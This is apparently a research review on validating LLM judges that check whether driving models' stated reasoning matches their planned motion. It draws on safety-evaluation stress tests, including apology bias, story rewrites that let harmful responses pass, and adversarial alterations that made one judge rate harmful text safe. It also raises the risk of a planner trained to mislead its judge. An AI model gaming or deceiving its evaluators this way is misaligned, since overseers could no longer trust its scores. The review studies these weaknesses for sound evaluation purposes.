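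The perfect scores for sideways movement are as suspect as the low mean. Mayumu and colleagues suggest that the trajectory decoder handles sideways shifts well but has no mechanism for committing to a speed. But Manalu and colleagues, who had the language model Qwen label each stated direction, found that for both Alpamayo models they tested, "left" or "right" in the text is almost useless for predicting which side the car reaches. The keyword study gives a condition for turns but none for nudging or lane keeping, and a loose condition could produce 100% on its own. The two results can't both be taken at face value, and Manalu and colleagues' is more informative because it checks direction.

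The measured rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledges an influence on its answer can change with the classifier alone. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which something had influenced an ordinary language model's answer. Text patterns alone found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, patterns backed up by LLM judges found it in 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet with a stricter definition, found it in 69.7%. For one model, the two methods that used judges differed by 30.6 percentage points.

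The pattern matcher counted a case as unfaithful whenever it found no match. NVIDIA's rule has the same default, but the Gemini prompt from Foutter and colleagues lets vague text pass. "Proceed with care" would therefore lower a driving model's score under the pattern matcher or NVIDIA's rule and raise it under the Gemini prompt.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

Marcu and colleagues timed one pass of each grader through a 500-question test set. Lingo-Judge took 10.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 took 812 seconds when it graded directly and 3,016 seconds when it planned the check first, mostly because the provider limited request rates. These are 2023 figures for one service, so the relative times matter more than the absolute ones.

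Evaluating ten models three times each on the 400 test scenarios of KITScenes LongTail produces 12,000 outputs. Judging them would take about four minutes at Lingo-Judge's rate and about five and a half hours at the faster of GPT-4's rates. Either is acceptable for a benchmark run once a month, but training can require a score for each of a million attempts, which would take GPT-4 19 days at the same rate. Marcu and colleagues were already sending requests in parallel, so going faster would require a higher limit from the provider. Keyword rules would add almost no time to training.

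Small trained classifiers fall between keyword rules and prompted judges. *BERT-as-a-Judge* makes the general case for them, based on tests across 36 models and 15 tasks in which word-matching methods correlated poorly with human judgement. Such a classifier needs labelled data, and new labels when the driving model's style changes.

The simpler methods are also easier to reproduce. Anyone with the word list and thresholds will get the same keyword verdicts in five years, and anyone with the saved weights can rerun the embedding classifier. A hosted judge may not give the same verdicts later. But the simpler methods also repeat their mistakes. A keyword rule that classifies "there is no need to stop" as an intention to stop will do so every time, and a larger sample won't average out the error. The error will also penalise whichever driving model uses that phrase most, which can change a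 ranking.

### When a closed list is enough

Closed methods are easiest to justify for Alpamayo, the model researchers have studied most. NVIDIA composed its training traces from a compact set of verbs tied to the fifteen driving decisions, so the model learned to write in a narrow style. The 300 outputs in the keyword study contained only 158 distinct traces. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 tag Alpamayo 1.5's traces with the same fifteen decisions, three of the sideways decisions (straddling the lane line, pulling over and aborting a manoeuvre) rarely or never appeared.

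There are so few distinct sentences that a person could label each one once, and code could look up the label whenever the sentence recurred. At a minute each, labeling all 158 would take less than three hours. Every repeated sentence would then have a label from a human reader, and only new sentences would need labeling.

When a driving model states its decision in fixed terms, code can compare that decision with the motion exactly, and a language model would add cost and a new source of error. Zhang and colleagues built a planner that states its decisions this way, and they describe another, DriveMA, that generates a meta-action before the trajectory.

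Closed methods would also look better if they could abstain. A keyword rule can return "no action found" instead of 0, and an embedding classifier can return "unclear" when no action is very similar or two are almost tied. Users can then report the consistency rate for the text the method could classify, and the share it couldn't. This takes no extra work, and it would have shown whether the 82 unexplained outputs in the keyword study were contradictions or gaps in the list.

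Abstaining can't recover the meaning of a longer plan, such as "Keep your speed unless the cyclist pulls out, then brake". A keyword rule finds an intention to hold speed and an intention to brake. An embedding classifier compresses the sentence into one list of numbers and picks one action. Either method could mark a correct drive as a contradiction. A language model can work out that the plan calls for braking if the cyclist pulls out and steady speed otherwise, but to judge the drive it also needs to be told whether the cyclist pulled out. Without that information, the right verdict is "cannot tell".

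An open-vocabulary judge is worth using on text like this and in comparisons between driving models that write in different styles, where a word list written for one model would lower the scores of the others. It also suits robots that handle objects, since a phrase like "tilt the jug until the glass is nearly full" doesn't clearly match any entry on a short list of motions.

Few projects need the judge for every output. A builder can run the closed method on everything and send the judge only the traces on which it abstains, plus a random sample of the rest. If the closed method abstains on 1,500 of 10,000 traces and the sample contains 500, the judge handles 2,000 and costs a fifth as much as it would on the full set. The sample is necessary because a closed method can give a wrong label instead of abstaining, as with "there is no need to stop". A person should read the cases where the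 two methods disagree, and can add phrases that repeatedly cause disagreement to the word list so that the judge handles fewer traces in the next run.

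## Stress tests of language-model graders in safety evaluation

Most evidence on what misleads an LLM judge comes from safety evaluation, where judges decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. A stress test keeps the content of a response fixed, changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict, and counts how many verdicts change. The safety studies contain no trajectories, so this section's claims about driving are inferences unless they cite a driving study.

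### Apologies, length and order

The 2023 MT-Bench study found that GPT-4 could favour an answer because of its position or length. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran a broader test with 11 judges from five model families and 2,303 pairs of chatbot responses on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one part, each judge compared a response with a copy that had an apology added at the front. The rest of the text was identical, including any harmful content such as conspiracy tweets, so the correct verdict was a tie.

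GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points, measured as wins minus losses. Eight other judges also favored it, by 39 to 83 points. Command R disfavored it by 49 points, and only Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

The effects were smaller when judges compared responses from two different chatbots. Adding the apology to all of one chatbot's responses moved its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order moved it by up to 29. A fake citation lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. Rewording a response at greater length moved it by less than 2.5 points. This differs from the 2023 result, perhaps because the longer answers in earlier studies also contained more information.

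A response that opens with an apology and a refusal but then complies resembles a mismatch between stated intent and motion. A grader might similarly pass a car still moving at 5.6 m/s because its trace reads "I am carefully slowing to a stop for the pedestrian." A builder can check this by grading the same trajectory twice, once with a plain "stop" and once with the fluent version.

In a driving test by Song and colleagues, swapping the order of the two paths changed 18% of the verdicts. In their other tests, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant run both orders and average the results. This balances out the bias in the overall rate, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right. A judge that scores one trace and one trajectory at a time avoids the problem.

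For the other biases, a majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions, was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71% and didn't predict which judges would resist these changes, so a judge with a good validation result still needs a stress test.

### Style, layout and authorship

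Some judges are small models trained only to detect harmful text. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four such models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, then had a language model rewrite every response in a new style. Human labels for the rewritten responses matched those for the originals at least 99% of the time.

When responses were rewritten as stories, HarmBench's judge missed 18 of 50 harmful ones, up from 6. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses. Two other judges also missed more harmful responses, while LLaMA Guard wrongly flagged a few more harmless ones. Rewriting the responses as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

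In driving, a judge might miss more unfinished stops when a model narrates the scene than when it writes only "Stop for pedestrian", and so rank the wordier model as more consistent. Eiras and colleagues didn't test a remedy. Converting every trace to a short standard form before judging it, as the split design does, might help, but could drop a condition such as "unless the cyclist pulls out".

They also tested responses altered to mislead the judge. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on ordinary text, rated every harmful response safe under two of the three kinds of alteration. In driving, the equivalent risk is that a planner's reasoning trace misleads the judge, and this risk is greatest if the planner is trained to raise the judge's score. Code that labels the motion from the waypoints offers some protection, because the trace cannot change those labels.

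Layout can matter too, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's stress-testing software, which changes the spacing, wording or length of a response and checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried it on four judges. The table gives the average percentage of scores that matched the expected ones on student essays, graded from 1 to 6, and on two sets of yes-or-no safety questions.

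| Change to the response | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting does more damage than rewording. But on the essays, even identical copies scored only 37.5%, so the low scores after formatting changes may not be due to formatting. The HarmBench results fit their conclusion better, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than spacing. Most of the tests used only 10 to 16 items, so small differences between scores mean little.

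For a driving judge, the equivalent change would be to supply the same speeds as a table, a list or JSON. Using one format throughout a project removes that variation within the project, but another project using a different format might get different results.

A good stress test also includes changes that should alter the verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) changes numbers at random to test whether a judge detects factual errors, and repeats sentences to test whether it rewards padding. For driving, changing the final speeds so that the car no longer stops should change the verdict, while padding the trace should not.

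A judge's favouritism towards its own model family is harder to isolate. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that some of their judges graded text from the judges' own model families and that Command R wrote the longer versions, but they don't measure the effect. The same risk exists in driving, where Foutter and colleagues used Gemini both to describe recorded drives and to judge consistency. A planner trained on such descriptions might write in a style that Gemini rates more highly. Using a judge from another family would remove this particular overlap.

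### Prompt wordings, repeated runs and new models

A judge's instructions can change a result as much as the text it grades. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts that shared one definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each prompt to the same set of responses from six chatbots to 400 harmful requests. Claude judged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under the most lenient prompt and 37.5% under the strictest. Even prompts with the same structure and framing, differing only in phrasing, produced gaps of up to 20.1 percentage points.

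The gap between prompts was 39.6 points for copyright requests, a quarter of the set, and no more than 5.4 points for any other category. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the prompt's wording seems to decide such cases. In driving, a stop that isn't due until after the trajectory ends may be similarly open to disagreement. If so, adding a sentence to the rubric on how to grade such stops would help more than general polishing.

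Zhang recommends publishing the exact prompt and suggests reporting the range across several wordings. This would reveal how much the results depend on wording, but not which prompt is right, because the experiment has no human labels. Spreading the prompts over three judge models reduced the average gap only from 13.4 points to 11.4, and agreement between configurations fell from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.47.

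A clearer definition helps only if the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their evaluations when the context or the safety definition differed from their existing assumptions. A model that judges driving might likewise apply its usual meaning of "stop" instead of the rubric's. Code can calculate the braking still needed and apply the limit so that the judge doesn't have to.

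Repeated runs caused less trouble. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that rerunning a judge at temperature 0 changed between 0% and 5.7% of its votes. They attribute this partly to the provider's software, which processes requests in varying batches, causing tiny numerical differences that can change a close verdict. Win rates moved by less than one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. They recommend averaging several runs. This is probably unnecessary for measuring a driving model's overall consistency rate, but it matters when a single verdict decides whether to reject a trajectory.

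A judge can also repeat the same mistake across runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identical prompts and background information for finding flaws in records of AI agents at work. The two models' weighted kappa was only 0.184 on whether a tool had failed. GPT-5.4 often reported a tool failure when an agent struggled to set up its software, which was an intended part of the task. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed much better, at 0.740, but rerunning it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding of the task. A driving judge could mistake the normal half-second before a car starts to brake for a contradiction. The prompt could state such facts, but GPT-5.4 misread some tasks despite the background it received.

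Changing to a newer model can reduce one bias and worsen another. In tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, GPT-4o favoured the apologetic copy less than GPT-4 Turbo did (83 points compared with 97), but presentation order changed its win rates by 15 points, compared with 4 for GPT-4 Turbo. A driving team that updates its judge should rerun the stress tests and rescore its old outputs before comparing results.

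### Scores in the middle of the scale

If a judge gives nearly every drive a middle score, its scores would not separate a missed stop from ordinary driving. The text-only judge in *DiffuJudge-AV* gave a score of 3 about 80% of the time, which shows that scores can cluster this way on driving questions.

The essay results from Dev and colleagues suggest that not every judge's scores crowd towards the middle. For one test, they generated essays aimed at each score from 1 to 6. They report the ordinary correlation between the judge's scores and the target scores, and also the concordance correlation, which drops if the judge's scores have a different average or spread from the targets. For GPT-4o the two were almost equal (0.960 and 0.955), so its scores can't have crowded much towards the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a wider gap (0.901 and 0.838), which could come from crowding or from scoring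 too strictly or too leniently throughout.

They also report that judges did worse on the six-point essay scale than on yes-or-no questions. Part of that gap is expected, because random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no answers right but only a sixth of the essay scores. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that replacing a graded driving rubric with yes-or-no questions would make the judge more accurate.

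### Errors that judges share

A majority vote corrects a judge's mistake only when most of the other judges don't make it too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is similar to comparing a trace with a description of the motion. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

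For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of one dataset, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. (Some of these "errors" are disputable, because the datasets include pairs on which people disagreed.)

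If the three models that label intents for Nguyen and colleagues shared errors to the same degree as Kohli's judges, they would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. Kohli also found that the judges' shared mistakes often involved reporting a contradiction where people saw none. In driving, the same error would produce false mismatches between reasoning and motion that voting could not remove.

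Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 across families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

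Kohli tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2% on this task. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's jury did better because its members had opposite biases, which can cancel out. For a driving judge, money for a fourth or fifth model is probably better spent on human labels, which can at least be used to identify the best single judge.

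Shared errors also make differences look more certain than they are. With ten judges and 100 pairs of responses, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a significant result in 79% of resampled panels when every vote counted as a separate observation, and in 52% when each pair counted once. A comparison of driving models should likewise count each drive once, however many judges score it.

### Reasoning Consistency Scanning

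Judging whether a language model's reasoning fits its answer is the task most similar to judging whether stated intent matches motion. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) presents a judge that does this for transcripts of safety evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then works through a fixed list of faults and assigns the first that applies. Hedging doesn't count as a fault, nor does considering several options before choosing one.

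The driving examples in this table are invented. Recall is the share of each fault that the scanner identified in a test set.

| Fault | What it means | Driving example | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't address the question | "This is an urban scene" | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The text argues for incompatible actions | "Stop here" and "keep moving" | 0 |
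| Apparent confusion | The text reaches no conclusion | A jumble of objects and rules | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | The answer goes against the conclusion | "Stop", then constant speed | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores a point the text raised | Mentions a cyclist, then leaves no room | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The text is too thin to explain the answer | "Proceed", then a complex manoeuvre | 0.83 |

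The test set has 60 transcripts, most of them real ones that Santano edited to introduce a fault. Overall precision was 0.96 and recall 0.71. A miss could mean either that the scanner passed a faulty transcript or that it only named the wrong fault. The scanner recognised all 15 consistent transcripts, and its precision on that label was 0.94, which implies that it passed only about one faulty transcript. If so, it detects faults better than it names them. But Santano revised the scanner and chose its model using the same 60 transcripts, so performance on new ones may be lower.

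Santano tested one remedy, changing the model. With the same prompt, recall was 0.39 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.71 for Opus 4.6. Even Opus identified none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning. If a trace called for both stopping and continuing, a driving judge with this weakness might consider only one of the two and pass a motion that matches it.

Santano then ran the scanner on transcripts from three other models and found inconsistency rates between 0% and 26%. In one clear case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to identify which stage of its development a text came from. Its reasoning first favoured pretraining, then settled on evaluation, but it answered "pretraining". When the plan in a driving trace changes partway through, a grader would likewise need to compare the motion with the final decision.

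Some flags reflect missing or thin reasoning rather than a contradiction of this kind. Gemini had the 26% rate, but its provider supplies only a summary of its reasoning, and the most common fault in its transcripts was reasoning too thin to explain the answer. The grader also gave a confident "inconsistent" verdict to one DeepSeek transcript that contained no reasoning. A driving study should report missing or shortened traces separately, because counting them as inconsistent would overstate how often a car's motion contradicts its stated intent.

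### Correcting a mismatch rate for the judge's errors

Two judges can be equally accurate and still produce very different mismatch rates. Dev and colleagues tested judges on 16 agent transcripts edited to break a rule and 16 edited to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each classified 26 of the 32 correctly. Opus missed 5 violations and wrongly flagged 1 compliant transcript, while Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4.

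Suppose two driving judges have those error rates, and each checks 1,000 outputs that include 100 real mismatches:

| | Judge A (Opus's error rates) | Judge B (Gemini's error rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Real mismatches caught | 69 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Real matches wrongly flagged | 56 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| Reported mismatch rate | 12.5% | 31.3% |

The true rate is 10%, but judge B's many false flags make it look three times as high.

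Let $\theta$ be the true mismatch rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real mismatches it catches) and $c$ its specificity (the share of real matches it passes). The reported rate $p$ combines correct and false flags:

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to LLM judges:

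$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

For judge A, $s = 11/16$ and $c = 15/16$, so the estimate is $0.0625 / 0.625 = 10\%$. For judge B, $s = 14/16$ and $c = 12/16$, which also gives $0.0625 / 0.625 = 10\%$. Because the denominator is 0.625, both judges also shrink differences between driving models. If one model's true mismatch rate is 10 points higher than another's, either judge will report a gap of only about 6 points.

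The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $s$ and $c$, which come from human-labelled pairs. If judge A had wrongly flagged 2 of the 16 matches instead of 1, the corrected rate would fall from 10% to 0%. With 3, it would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) warns that this can happen whenever the reported rate is below the false positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when $s + c$ is close to 1, because the denominator is close to zero.

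More labels make the corrected rate much steadier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognised similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. Correcting for those error rates changes a reported 12.5% to 11.1%, and one more false flag among the 94 would lower it only to 9.9%. The study calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers as well as the error rates. A driving study would resample whole drives instead of papers.

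The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same across the data. As with Lingo-Judge, they may vary with each planner's writing style, and also between straight roads and gentle bends, so the builder may need new labels for each.

With new labels available, another estimator called PPI++ starts from the mismatch rate that people found in the labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate according to how much more or less often the judge flags the full set than the sample:

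$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the human rate, the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's rates on the full set and the sample, and $\lambda$ sets the judge's weight. If people find mismatches in 10% of the sample, the judge flags 12.5% of the sample and 15% of the full set, and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the estimate is 11.5%. The formula has no small denominator to make the estimate unstable, but the sample has to represent the drives in the full set.

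When a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover much from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and reported no faults in one set of conversations. A judge of driving that rarely detects unfinished stops could also report a mismatch rate near zero, whatever the true rate. Someone has to read a random sample of the pairs it passed to estimate the true rate.

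## Reading the judge's rationales to find errors

A corrected mismatch rate estimates how many contradictions a set of drives contains, but it doesn't identify or explain them. A low score can mean that the planner didn't do what it wrote. It can also come from ambiguous text, a fault in converting the motion, or a mistake by the judge. The judge's rationales are a quick way to start sorting these out:

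1. Collect the low scores and a random sample of the high ones. Without the high scores, nobody would find the contradictions that the judge passed.
2. Read each rationale beside the reasoning trace, and note in a few words what seems to have gone wrong.
3. Group the notes by cause.
4. Check each case against the waypoints and the video, since a rationale is only the judge's account of them.
5. Fix the prompt, rubric or conversion code where the fault lies there, and count the remaining cases against the planner.

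The revised judge then needs a test on labelled pairs that nobody used while revising it.

Reading the rationales for 60 random low scores and 60 random high scores is a reasonable start. If a fault causes 5% of the low scores, the chance that a sample of 60 includes none of those cases is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. The same calculation applies to contradictions that received high scores.

*FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, includes a similar check. Experts reviewed a random 20% of the judge's results for each model. They marked a judgement invalid if, for example, it ignored a key requirement of the rubric or used a criterion that wasn't in the rubric. A driving judge makes the second mistake if it lowers a score because the car "should have braked earlier" when its rubric covers only whether the motion matches the text.

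*VERDI* (2026) extracts four groups of signals from a judge's written analysis and combines them with logistic regression to estimate how far to trust the verdict. When there are too many cases to read, a builder could read the least trusted verdicts first, in addition to the random sample. The signals are stronger for rubrics that check claims against a source than for rubrics about style, which is promising for a judge that checks a sentence against speeds.

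### Four causes of a low score

In the simplest case, the planner's motion contradicts its stated reasoning. Suppose it writes "Stop for the pedestrian at the crossing" with the crossing 25 m ahead, and the car holds 8 m/s for five seconds. The judge's rationale is that the speed never falls. The waypoints confirm this, since the car passes the crossing after about three seconds, so the case counts as a planner error.

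A driving model's text can also contradict itself. Nguyen and colleagues show a trace in which ORION describes a stationary car "directly in front of ego vehicle", then recommends maintaining speed partly because of "the absence of other vehicles and pedestrians". The simulated road was empty, so the car was also a hallucination. They checked answers by hand for conflicts like this between parts of an answer, and found them in 14.3% of ORION's answers. The rate was below 0.2% for the Alpamayo models, which write a single sentence.

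Errors are harder to attribute when the planner's text is ambiguous. For example, a planner writes "Give the cyclist room", and the car slows from 7 to 5 m/s and stays behind the cyclist. The judge gives a low score because the car didn't move sideways. But a driver can give a cyclist room by hanging back or by moving over, so the rubric needs a sentence that accepts either.

The rationale may not show that the judge chose between two meanings. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models questions about ranked preferences, some of which had no determinate answer. When neither of two bundles of items was clearly better, the models nearly always ranked them by their best item, and few responses flagged this as an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped on some tasks, but on one of them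 it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the question had an answer. A builder who adds "cannot tell" to a rubric should read a sample of the "cannot tell" answers too.

Very small inaccuracies can cause errors in converting the motion. The steering rule that Wagner and colleagues use takes the car's initial heading from the first two waypoints, 0.2 seconds apart, and measures how far the end of the path lies to the side of that line. Suppose the car drives perfectly straight, but the second waypoint is 5 cm too far left. The line then tilts left, and after three seconds the car appears to be about 0.7 m to the right of it. Above 60 km/h, an offset of 0.6 m is enough for the label "steer to the right". If the text said "steer straight", a judge given that label would report that the car steered right instead. Its rationale would sound reasonable, so someone would have to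 plot the waypoints to find the fault.

Finally, the judge itself can be wrong. A planner writes "Yield to the bus pulling out, then carry on", and the speeds are 9, 6, 4, 5, 7 and 8 m/s. The judge writes that the car "accelerates from 4 to 8 m/s, which is not yielding". Both numbers are correct, but the judge skipped the first two seconds, when the car yielded. Asking the judge to go through the stages in order, or giving it a solved example with two stages, might fix this.

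The counts show what to fix first. Suppose the judge gave 200 of 1,000 outputs a low score, and a person who read 60 of those 200 found 33 real contradictions, 12 judge errors, 9 ambiguous texts and 6 conversion faults. At that rate, about 110 of the 200 would be real contradictions. Judge errors would be twice as common as conversion faults, so it would make sense to work on the prompt before the conversion code.

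### What error analysis has found in driving models

Mayumu and colleagues found 78 mismatches in their keyword study of Alpamayo-R1. In 50 of them (64%), the text claimed the car would slow or stop while the trajectory carried on. That share partly reflects how often the model mentions braking, so it may overstate any particular weakness in braking. The failure rates were 37.9% for claimed stops and 31.0% for claimed decelerations, so 50 failures imply roughly 130 to 160 such claims in 300 outputs. The study doesn't break down the other 28 mismatches, but they can't involve keeping the lane or nudging, since both scored 100%.

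A failure rate of about a third is still high. Mayumu and colleagues blame the trajectory decoder, which would make the planner responsible for all 50 cases, but they report no test of this. Some of the 50 could be stops that weren't due until after the trajectory ended, or braking too gentle to reach the threshold. At five minutes a case, one person could check all of them against the video in about four hours.

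Nguyen and colleagues investigated why their scores were low near obstacles. When a stopped car blocked the lane, Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell from 96% at more than 20 m to 13% between 10 and 20 m. They traced the drop to timing. The car begins to brake early and reaches crawling speed well before the obstacle, while the text is still an instruction to slow down. Without this explanation, the drop would suggest that the planner's motion doesn't follow its text when the text matters most.

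This explanation doesn't cover every low score. Between 2 and 4 m/s, Alpamayo 1.5 held a nearly constant speed regardless of its text, which the benchmark's rules classified as acceleration in 1,204 of those 2,125 cases. Some of these texts may have contained "maintain speed", which the rules treat as acceleration at such speeds. If so, they belong with the ambiguous texts, but someone would have to read them to find out.

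### Whether the text or the motion was the better plan

Even a confirmed contradiction doesn't show whether the stated reasoning or the motion was right. Wagner and colleagues turned each model's stated actions into a path and compared it with the path the model planned. They found some mismatch in at least half of the scenarios for every model they tested.

Each of the four stated actions (speed and steering in the first three seconds and in the last two) has a fixed control value. Below 60 km/h, "decelerate slightly" means −1.29 m/s², and "steer slightly to the left" means a sideways shift of 0.98 m. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, then moves the car forward in steps of $\Delta t = 0.2$ s:

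$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{v\,\Delta t}{L}\tan\delta, \qquad v' = v + a\,\Delta t$$

Here $p$ is the position, $\theta$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle, $a$ the acceleration and $L$ the distance between the axles, 3.21 m. A prime marks the value after the step. The speed must also stay between a creeping speed and a maximum. A car that starts at 8 m/s and "decelerates slightly" slows to about 4.1 m/s in three seconds.

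Each path then gets a multi-manoeuvre score (MMS) from 0 to 10, based on the reference path it most resembles. A path like the expert's can score 10, the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed 7, and a reasonable path that doesn't follow the driving instruction 4. A path that leaves the road scores 1, one that crashes scores 0, and one that resembles none of the references scores 3.5. Uncomfortable driving lowers the score by up to two points. The stated actions win if their path scores higher, and Wagner and colleagues leave out ties.

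| Model | MMS of the model's own path | MMS of the path from stated actions | Stated actions win (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1 |
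| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that eight of the ten models reason well but fail to turn their reasoning into motion, and that the two Alpamayo models plan better paths than they describe. A contradiction between reasoning and motion therefore doesn't show which of the two to fix.

Good reasoning may explain less of the eight wins than this suggests. The better a model's own path is, the less often the path built from its text beats it (the rank correlation in the table is −0.85). AutoVLA's paths were on average 22 m away from the expert's, and almost any smooth path would beat many of those. The bicycle model turns every text into a smooth path, and the group tuned its control values on expert drives, so it probably accounts for some of the wins. A control experiment could measure how much by labeling each model's own path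 with the same ten phrases, running those labels through the bicycle model, and checking whether the resulting path also beats the original.

The test also puts the text at a disadvantage, which matters most for the strong planners. Even with labels from the expert's drive, the bicycle model scores only 5.93, because four short phrases can't describe a path in detail. Alpamayo 2's own paths score 5.06, so its text has little room to score higher. None of the ten phrases means "stop", and the car can't go below creeping speed, so the bicycle model can't carry out a correct decision to stop.

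Several other details limit what we can conclude from the win rates. For Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER, the path generated from the text was often compared with the straight path that the group substituted for copied trajectories. Ties could be common, since any two comfortable paths that resemble no reference both score 3.5, but the group doesn't say how many it left out. If the classifier mislabels a trace, the bicycle model generates a path for an action that the planner never stated. Other road users also don't react to either path. In a check on simulated scenarios, the MMS had a correlation of 0.59 with a score from simulations in which other road users do react.

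### Whether a rationale explains the judge's score

A rationale that points to a real error is useful no matter how the judge arrived at its score. It is less useful as an explanation of the score, because a judge can write a plausible reason that did not determine the score.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by attaching labels to the responses that a judge compared, then swapping the labels. Judges consistently favoured a response labelled "new (2025)" over one labelled "old (1950)", and a supposedly human response over a supposedly machine-written one. No justification gave the label as a reason. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) ran a similar test and found that judges mentioned the label, but rarely. On creative writing, labels changed more verdicts than on factual answers, and judges acknowledged the labels less often. Comparing a sentence with speeds is closer to the factual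 task, so a judge of driving may be less vulnerable, though neither study tested one.

The rationale can change even when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or a badge that carried no information. For the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after a swap, they embedded the two rationales, $x$ and $y$, and measured the distance between them:

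$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

They report that labels substantially influenced the explanations. A driving team could repeat the test by adding a well-known planner's name to the judge's input, then replacing it with an unknown one. It should first measure how much the rationales from two identical runs differ, because a language model's wording can also vary by chance.

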